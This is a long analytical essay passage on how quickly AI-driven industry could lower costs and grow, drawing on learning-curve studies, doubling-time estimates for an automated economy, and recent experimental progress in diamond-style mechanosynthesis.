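Peter Thompson re-examined the records of the wartime Liberty shipyards in 2001 and found that the yards had invested much more in equipment than earlier researchers had realised. He concluded that this investment explained a large part of the gains credited to practice. Some of the remaining gain came from lower quality, because hurried yards built ships whose hulls were more likely to crack. Practice still helped, but an AI planning production would not get the same gains without also buying the cranes and welding equipment.

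The evidence is mixed on whether a larger scale of production lowers costs. Nagy and colleagues found that a rule based only on annual output predicted costs almost as well as Wright's law, and inferred that scale matters. In the wartime data, however, monthly output had almost no effect on cost once the analysis accounted for experience and time.

Research may explain some of the fall in costs that seems to come from practice. Lafond and colleagues describe a study of chemical products by Sinclair and others, which found that cost fell most closely in line with output for the products on which the firm had run specific research projects. A firm that expects to make a lot of something has more reason to study how to make it cheaply, so production can lower costs by justifying research.

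Rising input prices can increase costs even as more units are made. Solar panels became more expensive for a few years in the 2000s, partly because their materials did. AI that redesigned the panel factory would not automatically make the silicon cheaper, though it could redesign the silicon factory too.

### Reactors, wind turbines and solar panels

Costs sometimes rise as an industry gains experience. France built 58 reactors of broadly similar design, mostly in the 1970s and 1980s, under what look like ideal conditions, with central planning, standard designs, stable regulation and short construction times. If costs had fallen by 20% with each doubling of the number built, the last reactor would have cost about a quarter as much as the first. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, estimates that a unit of capacity instead cost about 3.5 times as much in the newest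 reactors as in those of 1974, and describes this increase as "negative learning".

Those figures turned out to be too high. Lévêque and Escobar Rangel explain that Grubler worked from estimates because the actual costs were not public. France's Court of Auditors published them in 2012, and Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used them that year in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, putting the increase from the first reactor to the last at about 1.5 times.

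They also found that costs fell as the French built more reactors of the same size and type. Costs still rose overall because France moved to larger models twice. Each new model was more expensive, and its builders had to relearn some of the work. The final series had only four reactors, so the number built doubled only twice. Standard designs therefore seem to help if designers leave them unchanged for long enough.

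Solar electricity, by contrast, is now about 10,000 times cheaper than in 1957, according to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026). Since 1990 the cost of panels has fallen by about 12% a year, and so has the cost of everything else in a solar farm, such as wiring, installation and permits. The price of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, but the cost of installing them and connecting them to the grid has not fallen.

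Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest that size explains the difference. Solar panels have stayed about the same size, so installers keep repeating the same job. Turbine makers have cut the cost of wind power largely by building bigger turbines, which are harder to install. If the trends continue, the cost of wind power will level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, while the cost of solar power will fall to about $8 by 2050, or $12 to $15 if its growth slows as expected.

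If part of a technology's cost doesn't fall, it limits how far the total can fall, much as slow experiments limit overall speedup under Amdahl's law. If half of a machine's cost falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production and the other half stays the same, ten doublings reduce the total by only 45%. Superintelligent AI would therefore have to find ways to cut the cost of installation as well as manufacturing.

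Small standard units also give engineers more chances to learn. Factories have made several billion solar panels, which is more than 30 doublings from the first one, while 58 reactors is fewer than six doublings. A panel maker can change one step in the process, test the next batch within days and discard it if the change was a mistake, whereas a reactor builder may wait ten years to find out whether a change worked and can't discard the reactor if it didn't.

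This advantage depends partly on design, so AI could create it in other industries. Engineers who wanted cheap reactors might do better to build thousands of small identical ones than a few large ones, even if each small reactor was less efficient. But some products can't be divided into smaller units, and many small units may need more material or more connections than a single large one.

### How much AI could learn from each unit

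If factories improve mainly because people think about production data, superintelligent AI could learn far more from each unit. Suppose it learned as much from one unit as today's engineers learn from ten. At a learning rate of 20%, costs would then fall tenfold after about 130 units instead of 1,300. If AI instead raised the learning rate to 40%, costs would fall tenfold after about 23 units.

Failures that appear only in production are harder to prevent. If a fault affects one unit in 1,000, and nobody can predict it or provoke it with a harsher test, a factory has to make about 3,000 units for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. AI might then find the cause in minutes rather than weeks and correct every factory the same day, but the factory would still have had to make the units. But many faults are much more common, and AI could catch those within the first few dozen units.

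Several older findings suggest that thinking can improve technology without more production. The wartime study's review cites a 1945 study by Searle, which found that the rate of improvement differed more between shipyards than between types of ship in the same yard. Better management would presumably have helped the slow yards without any extra ships being built. The review also cites Funk and Magee, who showed that some technologies improved significantly before commercial production began.

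Baumgärtner and Farmer also found that when a country's solar or wind installation costs are unusually high, they move back towards the world average over roughly five to seven years. They attribute this to countries learning from each other. AI could pass on the same lessons at once, but local wages and permit rules would take longer to change.

A car factory studied by the economists Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. According to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, the factory had built prototypes to remove major problems before regular production began. Even so, average defects per car then fell by more than 80% in eight weeks. A second shift started in the eighth week, after watching the first for a week, and didn't go through the same period of high defects.

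The second shift's good start suggests that lessons are easy to pass on once learned, but it doesn't show why the first shift took eight weeks. If the factory knew about most of the defects within days and was short of people to trace and fix them, AI could have shortened the period a lot. If new defects kept appearing as more cars came off the line, AI would have had to wait for those cars to be built. Telling these explanations apart would take a record of when each defect first appeared and when it was fixed, because the average defect rate is consistent with both.

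Another test would compare two identical production lines running at different speeds. If engineers' time limits improvement, the slower line should improve more per unit, because engineers have longer to study each one. If improvement depends on seeing failures, both lines should improve by about the same amount per unit. Adding AI to one of two lines running at the same speed would measure its effect more directly.

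Nobody appears to have published a learning curve for a product that AI both designs and manufactures. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) write that they have no trustworthy data on how cost falls with output even for ordinary robots. To predict how fast robot production could accelerate, they use rates from industries run by people, where halving the cost has usually taken one to ten doublings of output.

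## How fast automated industry could double

Laboratories and factories can expand only as fast as industry makes their equipment. Industry can't expand very fast at present because new factories need workers. Full automation, in which AI and machines do all the cognitive and physical work of production, would remove that limit. Factories could build more factories, then better ones, and physical production might grow faster and faster. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought call this an industrial explosion.

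Forecasters usually describe its speed by a doubling time. If output grows at a steady rate g, compounding continuously,

doubling time = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.69 / g

A growth rate of 0.59 a year, for example, means that output rises by 80% in a year and doubles in 14 months.

### Directed workers, then robots

Davidson and Hadshar expect three stages. At first, AI watches human workers through cameras and tells each one what to do. Robots then take over the physical work. Finally, atomic-scale machines do the manufacturing, because small things take less time to build.

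They estimate that the first stage would multiply physical output by about ten. AI might make the average worker as productive as the best (a factor of 2) and the average firm as well run as the best (a factor of 3), while people who lose office jobs move into manual work (another factor of 2). Together these give a factor of 12, which they round down to ten. Some of this is probably double counting, since well-run firms do well partly because they have good workers. The workers would also need more machines, because figures from another study, described below, imply that running every American plant around the clock would only about double what the existing machines produce.

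For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long robots and factories would take to double in number. American manufacturing adds about $2.6 trillion of value a year using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Their note prints both figures as billions rather than trillions, which doesn't change the ratio.) If the whole sector produced only more buildings and equipment for itself, it would double its stock in 5.4 / 2.6, or about 2.1 years. They then reduce this to a year or less, mainly because AI would manage the factories better.

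That division is a little crude. New factories could start making more factories at once, which would shorten the doubling time to 1.4 years. But if a tenth of the equipment wears out each year, the doubling time is 1.8 years before any gain from better management.

The note also calculates how soon a robot would pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would take five months. But a robot's present price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, and rapid growth would require new factories. Allowing for this brings the estimate back to about a year. The main text gives roughly one year and the appendix gives "a few years", so one year is best read as the fast end of the range. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

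### Doubling in days

Later doublings could be faster. If robots become twice as cheap to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and the growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar infer from the learning curves of other industries that this would happen after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. Starting from a doubling time of one year, those assumptions give:

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Growth before the stock doubles every 11 days | Time taken |
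|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 times | 1.9 years |
| 3 | 33,000 times | 5.8 years |
| 5 | 34 million times | 9.7 years |

This pattern can't continue for long. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the number of robots would become infinite after six years. Davidson and Hadshar extend the learning curves only to the number of robots the Earth could power. If 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet ran robots that used 100 watts each, there could be 100 trillion of them, about a billion times the number of humanoid robots made so far. At that number, the curves give doubling times between a few days and less than a second. No factory could copy itself in less than a second, so at least the most favourable curve must flatten out well before that point.

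The energy assumption is also extreme. To supply that much energy, solar panels that are 20% efficient would have to catch a quarter of the sunlight reaching the Earth, nearly as much as falls on land.

Davidson and Hadshar therefore check the answer against how fast animals multiply. In ideal conditions, a fruit fly population can double in about a day and a rat population in six weeks. They conclude that a doubling time of days or weeks is a reasonable limit for robots. Epoch AI considers such comparisons weak evidence, objecting that a different choice of example gives a different answer. Flies also eat sugar and protein that other organisms have already made, whereas a robot factory has to start from ore. Davidson and Hadshar concede that flies may be too simple to rebuild an economy and offer them only as proof that something with a brain can multiply that fast.

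### The fastest growth that present methods allow

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, bases his estimate on government statistics instead. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), he asks how fast an economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made and used only today's production methods. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate this maximum growth rate.

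Suppose, for example, that an economy has only two industries, steel and machines. Making $100 of machines a year takes $40 of steel and a factory containing $100 of machines, and making the steel takes another $60 of machines. So $160 of machines produce $100 of new machines a year, and the economy can grow at 100 / 160, or 0.625 a year, and double in 13 months. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, the rate falls to 0.525. To grow at this speed, the economy has to make steel and machines in the ratio of 40 to 100, because machine factories would stand idle if there were too little steel.

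With many industries, the same reasoning gives

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the yearly output of every industry. For each dollar of an industry's output, table A gives the materials it uses up, D the replacements it needs for worn-out equipment, and B the equipment and buildings it must own. In the equation, total output exactly covers materials, replacements and new capacity. The maximum growth rate is the value of g for which the equation has a solution with positive output in every industry.

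Binder solved this for 398 American industries, using data from 2017. The table gives growth rates per year as he adds each complication:

| What the calculation includes | Plants run day and night but stop for maintenance | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computers replace workers, at a cost | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the equipment | 0.70 | 1.20 |
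| New equipment takes a month to start work, new buildings six months | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The fourth row is his main result, a doubling time of between 14 and 9 months. Plants can't run nonstop in practice, so a real economy could approach 9 months but not reach it. In the last row the doubling times are 26 and 15 months. With free labour and plants running as they do now, coarser data for 16 rich countries gave an average rate of 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the detailed American calculation, so the result isn't specific to the United States.

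Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, because it hardly ever rests, and that a $425,000 share of a data centre can do the thinking of 130 workers. In his table, if robots cost ten times as much and replacing a worker takes ten times as much computing, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, which lengthens the doubling time from about 10 months to 18. Growth is still extremely fast, but the change is large enough to contradict his essay for a general audience, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), where he writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly.

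Energy makes a similar difference. Binder calculates that building four times today's stock of buildings and equipment would use up most of the world's recoverable oil. Iron and aluminium are plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. If an economry replaced fossil fuels with solar panels and batteries at the costs expected for 2030, its growth rate would be 0.45 before accounting for construction delays, compared with the 0.70 in the table. Binder accepts that such an economy would take closer to two years than one to double. Two years is probably the fairer figure for an economy that is to keep growing through several doublings.

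### Waiting for buildings

Construction delays matter more when the economy is growing quickly, because the materials in a half-finished factory could have gone into equipment that was already making more machines. If equipment starts work τ years after its materials are committed, its effective cost is multiplied by e^(gτ), where g is the economy's continuous annual growth rate. At g = 0.49, a two-year delay makes a building's effective cost 2.7 times as high.

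The average wait is roughly half the construction time, since builders use some of the materials only at the end. Binder's figures for delays in buildings alone are:

| Average wait | Construction time | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 0.73 | 11 months |
| 6 months | 1 year | 0.68 | 12 months |
| 1 year | 2 years | 0.60 | 14 months |
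| 2 years | 4 years | 0.49 | 17 months |

A two-year wait cuts the growth rate by more than a third, but the economy still doubles in under a year and a half. The drop is limited because buildings make up only about half of the capital.

Binder's example of the best current practice is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which he says took 168 days to build. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, give eight months from breaking ground to the first trial cars. The figures would agree if the 168 days were working days. The difference has little effect on Binder's main result, because he assumes an average wait of six months, which corresponds to a year of construction.

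The Shanghai factory is a less reliable guide to other kinds of construction. Denain and Rivière estimate that similar projects outside China take two years or more, and TSMC's first Arizona chip plant took over four years from announcement to production. Robots that build day and night might shorten these times, but they would still have to wait for permits and for concrete to harden.

### Shifting towards machinery

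Today's economy could not immediately grow at the maximum rate, because too little of its output is machinery and construction. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1.1% in the United States now, and construction makes up nearly 20%, compared with 4.7%. Someone would first have to build the extra machine-tool plants, steelworks and power stations.

A simple calculation shows how long this might take. Suppose that investors put a tenth of the present economy's output into a fully automated sector, which reinvests all its own output and grows at 0.59 a year. If the automated sector needs capital worth two years of the present economy's output to match it, it takes

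t = ln(1 + 2 × 0.59 / 0.1) / 0.59 = 4.3 years

If a hundredth of output were invested, the doubling would take 8.1 years. Cutting investment tenfold to this level delays the doubling by less than four years, because most of the growth comes from the automated sector itself.

Binder modelled the change industry by industry, without letting household consumption fall. Machinery and metal production can double within months because they start small. Electricity is slower because power stations need a lot of equipment and are already a substantial part of the economy. He estimates that electricity production would double in about four years and double again in another two. With less saving and longer construction times, the first doubling could take nearly seven years.

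If Binder is right, Ajeya Cotra's timetable of "a year or two" for molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft would be harder to meet. The world would have more machine tools and robots by then but not much more electricity, so the AIs would have to build those technologies mostly with the industry that already existed, or invent much better machines first.

### Energy payback time

Better machines could raise the limit, and Binder has also asked by how much. He looked at energy because every industry needs it and power stations take unusually long to generate as much energy as was used to build them. This period is called the energy payback time. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and generates 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all its output went into making more panels, the number of panels couldn't grow faster than 10% a day, or double in less than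 about seven days.

Present solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive outdoors for 25 years. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, old panels soon make up a tiny part of the total, so making them durable is hardly worthwhile. Binder designed a solar power system to last one year. It uses very thin light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a kind of crystal that manufacturers don't yet use on a large scale, along with iron-air batteries for the night and power lines 1,000 kilometres long. Making the system takes about 0.9 megajoules for each watt of average output. A watt is one joule a second, so the system generates that much energy in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days.

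The factories that make the panels take energy to build too, and the faster the economy grows, the less time each factory has to earn back its own cost. Binder allows for this with

10.4g + 154g² = 1

where g is now the growth rate per day. The first term covers the energy that goes directly into the solar system, and the second covers the factories. The solution is 0.054 a day, a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building factories raise it to 16 days, and slow deliveries between factories could raise it to about a month.

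These figures are limits only on how fast the energy supply could grow, so a solar power system that doubles in two weeks doesn't imply that the whole economy could double that fast. When Binder made energy free in his model of present industry, the maximum growth rate rose only from 1.15 to 1.5 a year, because steel and machine tools then became the limit. He thinks the production of chips, robots and vehicles might be even harder to speed up.

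The design may also run short of materials. At 100 terawatts, about five times the world's current energy use, it would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain. Binder suggests getting iodine from seawater and designing panels without caesium. The calculation is a good example of exploratory engineering, with the usual weakness that nobody has built the system.

### Full automation and scarce parts

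All these estimates assume that machines can do every job in production. In April 2026 Denain and Rivière wrote that most humanoid robots couldn't yet do much useful work. Binder replies that control is what they lack. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled work when something intelligent directs them. He thinks an AI able to do every remote job could direct them too. That is plausible, but remote-controlled arms are usually slower than hands, and his figures depend on robots that are at least as fast as hands.

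Some tasks may still need people. Jones and Tonetti (2026) argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that such "weak links" would restrain explosive growth, because the tasks that improve most slowly limit total output. Binder answers that people freed from other jobs could do the remaining tasks. If one task in 20 still needs people, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. At a doubling time of 14 months, that would take about five years. His answer works well if the remaining tasks are easy to learn, but much less well if they take years of practice.

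Binder's calculation could also miss bottlenecks, because his tables list 398 industries but his data on the equipment they own cover only about 70 broader groups. If one rare machine took years to make, that delay would be lost in its group's average. Denain and Rivière looked for bottlenecks in humanoid robots part by part. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. If robot makers bought the world's entire supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, compared with 16,000 in 2025.

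At one doubling a year, robot makers would reach that limit in about five years, which gives suppliers time to expand. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand at the end of 2027 could bring production to between 5 and 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. They assume ordinary human management and leave out robots that help build robots. American fighter production grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War. Output of one product can therefore double in about eight months without automation if a government diverts enough of the economy to it.

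Computer chip production would be harder to double quickly. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* points out that the machines that print the finest circuits take 12 to 18 months to deliver, and that engineers find many defects only by running real wafers. It suggests that even human-level AI with robot bodies might raise the industry's growth rate by only 20% to 30% over the next two or three years. Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chipmaking is a small part of the physical capital, so the economy could make up for slow deliveries by expanding that sector. But he accepted that he might have missed a bottleneck within a larger sector. His reply would be more convincing if he had modelled the makers of circuit-printing machines separately, since they too need parts that few firms can make.

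### Why economists expect much less

Most economists expect far slower growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median forecast in every group was that the American economy would grow 2.5% a year. In a scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and does them as cheaply and reliably, economists still expected growth of only 3.5% a year, which would double the economy in 20 years.

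Binder argues that forecasting slow growth amounts to forecasting that full automation won't happen. The survey doesn't quite support this, because the economists were imagining machines that could do most of the work. However, the scenario described what AI could do, not how widely people used it, and it left some tasks to people. The economists' reasons included slow adoption, government policy and limited infrastructure. They were also forecasting GDP, which measures the value of goods and services, while Binder measures physical output. If machines became so abundant that they were nearly worthless, physical output could grow much faster than GDP. These differences explain part of the 17-fold gap in doubling times, but surely not all of it.

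Binder's calculation doesn't show how likely automation is. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder argues that the profits would be too large to refuse, because if one country banned the robots, another would allow them and soon be far richer. This is a decent reason to think that someone would eventually try, but it is weaker evidence about when, because a country that allowed the robots would still need chips, machine tools and robots, perhaps from countries that had banned them.

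### More machines and new machines

Industry could double every year without any new inventions. Binder assumes no new technology beyond the AI and robots that replace workers. After ten doublings in his model, an economy would have about 1,000 times as many steelworks and machine tools, but no molecular assembler. The faster doublings that Davidson and Hadshar expect require better robots, and developing those robots requires experiments and production experience, as with any other invention.

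More machines would still help research. If thinking is a poor substitute for equipment (σ = 0.5), fixed equipment limits research output to 3.3 times its present level. Each doubling of equipment doubles that limit, so five doublings at 14 months each would raise it to more than 100 times the present level in about six years. Laboratories use only a small share of the world's machines, so a society that gave them priority could probably expand them much sooner than the economy as a whole.

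The extra equipment would let laboratories run more experiments at once, but it would do little to shorten the time needed for experiments that must be done in sequence. Industry growing at 0.59 a year would reach about 19 times its original size in the five years a laboratory needs to run five one-year tests one after another.

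## Molecular manufacturing as a test case

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random until some react. Drexler proposed a more controlled method in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). A stiff arm would build a part by mechanosynthesis, pressing one reactive fragment after another onto chosen spots. Other machines would fit the parts together, and the products could include more such machines.

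Drexler favoured diamond and similarly stiff materials because heat keeps atoms moving, and the end of a floppy arm would wander too far to hit the right atom. The machines would be fast because they are small. An arm a million times shorter than a person's, with its tip moving at the same speed, can make a million times as many strokes per second. In 1986 Drexler estimated that a machine of up to a billion atoms, adding a million atoms a second, could copy itself in about 17 minutes.

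### Fat fingers, sticky fingers and rubber clocks

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued that such machines could never work. To control a reaction, he said, a machine has to control all the atoms around the site, and fingers made of atoms are too fat to fit into so small a space. The fingers would also be too sticky, because a fragment that bonds to one may not come off.

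Drexler replied that his design uses a tool, not fingers. The tool carries one fragment already bonded to it, and the outcome depends on the tool's shape, its restricted movement and the relative strength of the bonds. He pointed out that enzymes, and the ribosomes that build a cell's proteins, already position molecules precisely. In a published exchange in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, which rules out many materials an engineer would want. This left open whether anyone could control reactions this way outside water.

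Stickiness, at least, was a real problem. titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, compares it to laying bricks by gluing your hand to the brick, gluing the brick to the wall, and then ripping your hand away in the hope that the glue on your hand gives first. titotal describes a calculation from the 2000s for a tool in which two germanium atoms hold a pair of carbon atoms. Bonding the pair to diamond was easy, but when the tool pulled back, it took less energy for the carbon to come away with it than to stay behind. In simulations, the tool failed to leave the carbon in place four times out of five. In a later simulation, it succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

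The physicist Richard Jones raised a different objection in 2008. He doubted that tiny rigid machines would work even if someone could build them, because friction, sticky surfaces and constant jostling matter far more at that scale. He compared the problem to a rubber clock tumbling in a clothes dryer. Freitas and Merkle (2008) gave nine brief answers in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*. They wrote that most small diamond crystals keep their structure if other atoms cap their surfaces properly, and that experiments had shown that surfaces whose atoms don't line up can slide with very little friction. They called the remaining problems "research challenges, not showstoppers", and said that diamond machinery had not yet received any intense research, whereas Jones had counted 15 years of it.

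Several of the nine answers are about medical robots in the bloodstream and don't apply to a factory in a sealed vacuum, where friction and surface stability still matter. Freitas and Merkle had reasonable theoretical support, but nobody has yet built and run a diamond gear of the size they had in mind, so Jones's objection is still open.

### The plan for a nanofactory by 2030

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle had begun working towards such a factory in 2000, in what became the Nanofactory Collaboration. The group's web page *What is a Nanofactory?* lists four things it needed: mechanosynthesis with diamond, machines to assemble the parts, millions of assembly lines running at once, and software to design it all. According to titotal, the group hoped to finish the first three stages of its plan by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

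By 2010 the Nanofactory Collaboration had 25 participants in four countries but very little money. It valued its donated time and equipment at about $200,000 a year until 2007 and $800,000 a year after that. The schedule had assumed $1 million to $5 million a year, so the missed dates are only weak evidence about how hard the technology is.

Nearly all the work was theoretical. In 2007 the group finished a three-year study of 65 reaction sequences and nine tools, which together could in principle build diamond and the tools themselves. titotal found just one team of experimenters, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty had criticised the idea in a 2004 debate, but corresponding with Freitas led him to join. His experiments began in 2008 with about $3 million over five years, mostly British public money.

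Moriarty's team gave up on diamond after ten months of work had produced only a few blurred images of its surface. He told titotal that the main problem was the microscope's tip. On silicon, an experimenter can repair a damaged tip by pushing it gently into the surface, which coats it with fresh silicon. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. Good diamond surfaces are also much harder to prepare than silicon ones. The team turned to silicon and built a tiny mechanical switch by pushing atoms with the tip.

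titotal concluded in 2023 that the field was "fairly dead" and guessed that nanofactories would take at least another 60 years at the current rate of research, if they ever came. The enthusiasts' record gave some reason for doubt. In 1999 Yudkowsky had expected the technology by 2010.

### The field that had gone private

Research was proceeding much faster than titotal could see. A member of the research team explains in the Somewhereville blog post *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) that papers on the subject stopped in 2011 because patent applications replaced them. Another post on the blog, *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, mentions a firm called Nanofactory Corporation, which the banknote printer Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017. Henderson (2019) reports in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* that the printer was planning to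 spend $220 million on the project over five years, including $40 million from the Canadian government. Even if those are Canadian dollars, the yearly budget was about 40 times the Nanofactory Collaboration's peak yearly budget.

The resulting company, CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, began publishing its experiments in 2025, with Freitas and Merkle among the authors. In May 2026 it reported that it had placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon. titotal had cited the same task on diamond as one that had proved too hard, and had suggested that the earlier group might have made progress if it had also studied silicon.

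### A microscope turned upside down

A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp metal needle over a surface. A small electric current flows between the needle and the surface, and because the current changes steeply with distance, researchers can use it to locate single atoms. The needle can also push atoms around. But experimenters often don't know how the atoms at its tip are arranged, and the arrangement can change whenever the needle touches something. This makes the needle a poor tool for chemistry that has to give the same result each time.

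*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes CBN's solution. The team replaced the needle with a silicon chip that ends in a flat plateau, and scattered tall, identical molecules over the surface below. As the chip moves, each molecule acts as a needle and produces an image of the plateau. The same molecules supply the material for building on the plateau. The team knows the molecules' structure because chemists made them. It can restore the plateau by heating the chip to 1,200 °C. In the first trials, the molecules removed a chosen hydrogen atom 27 times out of 28.

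The tool for adding carbon is a small cage with the same structure as a fragment of diamond, except that a germanium atom replaces one of the carbons. Three legs hold it upright. On top sits a pair of carbon atoms under a protective cap of iodine. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, place the carbon as follows, at 4 kelvin (−269 °C) and in a vacuum:

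1. They take an image of the plateau, which is silicon covered with hydrogen, and choose a site.
2. Voltage pulses knock off two hydrogen atoms, leaving two reactive silicon atoms.
3. Away from the site, a higher voltage removes the tool's iodine cap and exposes the carbon.
4. They line up the tool with the site and set the voltage to zero, so that only mechanical movement drives the reaction.
5. They bring the surfaces together and apart again, going 50 picometres deeper each time (less than half the length of the carbon pair) and taking a new image after each attempt.
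6. When the image changes, the carbon has bonded to the silicon and broken away from the germanium. Its free end then tips over and bonds to the other silicon atom.
7. They move to an unused molecule and take another image to check the result.

The team drew an X out of nine carbon pairs in this way. It also put a second pair onto one already in place, which made a chain of four carbon atoms, and then built two such chains side by side. These are the results for each step of that last sequence:

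| Step | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place another beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article from a cryonics organisation, argues that fat and sticky fingers are design problems rather than fundamental barriers. That seems right for sticky fingers, because the tool usually lets go. The fat fingers problem partly remains, since the success rate was lowest in the last step, where the tool works right next to a finished chain. One wrong product kept appearing there, perhaps because the carbon sometimes bonded to the neighbouring chain. Crowding may get worse in denser structures. The experiments hardly test Jones's objection, because they involve no moving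 parts and take place at a temperature where atoms barely jostle.

### Errors

Multiplying the four success rates gives about 70%, so about three in ten attempts to place these eight carbon atoms would fail at some step. Longer sequences fail much more often. If every step succeeds 97% of the time, a hundred-step sequence succeeds only about 5% of the time.

Correcting mistakes would help a lot. If the microscope caught every failure and the team could repair nine out of ten, a sequence of a hundred steps would succeed 74% of the time, but a sequence of a thousand would succeed only 5% of the time. Building a machine of a billion atoms, two atoms at a time, would take 500 million placements. For an even chance of getting them all right, no more than about one placement in 700 million could go wrong and stay unrepaired. Cells copy DNA about this accurately because they check and repair their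 work. A machine designed with spare parts could also tolerate some faults.

CBN has started work on repairs. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on bare silicon, where the original tool deposited carbon in only 107 of 197 trials and often tore out a silicon atom instead. The team then designed another tool to remove silicon deliberately, with carbon in place of the germanium atom and shorter legs. The new tool worked in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, a temperature that cheap liquid nitrogen can maintain. When one operation left a stray silicon atom behind, the team removed it with another operation.

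Even 163 successes in 163 attempts is consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 2%. A machine can also repair only the faults it can identify, and 11 of the 24 failures in the carbon sequence left one-off features that Cowie and colleagues couldn't explain.

### Eight hundred thousand years per nanogram

Speed is a bigger problem than errors. A nanogram of carbon, about the mass of a single human cell, contains 50 trillion atoms. A single tool that placed two atoms every second would need about 800,000 years to assemble that much. The real process is much slower because the team takes an image after every small advance. If each two-atom placement took an hour, the nanogram would take nearly three billion years.

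So molecular manufacturing needs huge numbers of tools, much faster ones, or both. The table shows how many tools would have to work without a break:

| Carbon placed per day | Tools needed at one placement a second | Tools needed at a million placements a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 nanogram | 290 million | 290 |
| 1 gram | 290 million billion | 290 billion |
| 1 kilogram | 290 billion billion | 290 trillion |

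Chip factories might be able to make the first few million tools, though each tool would have to move with a precision finer than the width of an atom. Reaching 290 trillion would almost certainly require the tools to make more tools. CBN's tools are very far from being able to do this. Each molecule delivers a single carbon pair, then the chip moves on to an unused molecule, and nobody has shown how to reload the used ones.

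Self-copying would greatly shorten the timetable. Starting from one machine, 48 doublings give about 280 trillion. At Drexler's 17 minutes per copy, that would take about 14 hours, if heat and raw materials allowed. Even at a week per doubling, it would take less than a year. Nearly all the delay would therefore come before the first self-copying machine was built.

### Could AI take a shorter route?

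Yudkowsky has long argued that superintelligent AI could achieve molecular manufacturing quickly by starting from biology. The AI would design proteins and order them from commercial laboratories. The proteins would assemble themselves into something like an artificial ribosome, which would build machines from tougher materials. Those machines would then build others from diamond-like materials. This route has the advantage of starting with many molecules, since a millionth of a gram of a typical protein contains about ten trillion.

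The opening stage looks more realistic than it did a few years ago, because AI models can now design proteins that bind a chosen target, succeeding about a quarter of the time. But placing atoms is much harder than binding a target. titotal doubts that a "wiggly" biological machine would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does, and doesn't see how it would stop tools from sticking to each other. Cells build very precise structures with floppy parts, but they use gentler chemistry than diamond requires.

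titotal's main reply is about experiments. Exact quantum calculations are too expensive to replace them, and a laboratory can't go through its trials as fast as a computer plays games of Go. People have to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and work out why the last attempt failed. An automated laboratory could avoid some of this, but someone would have to build it first.

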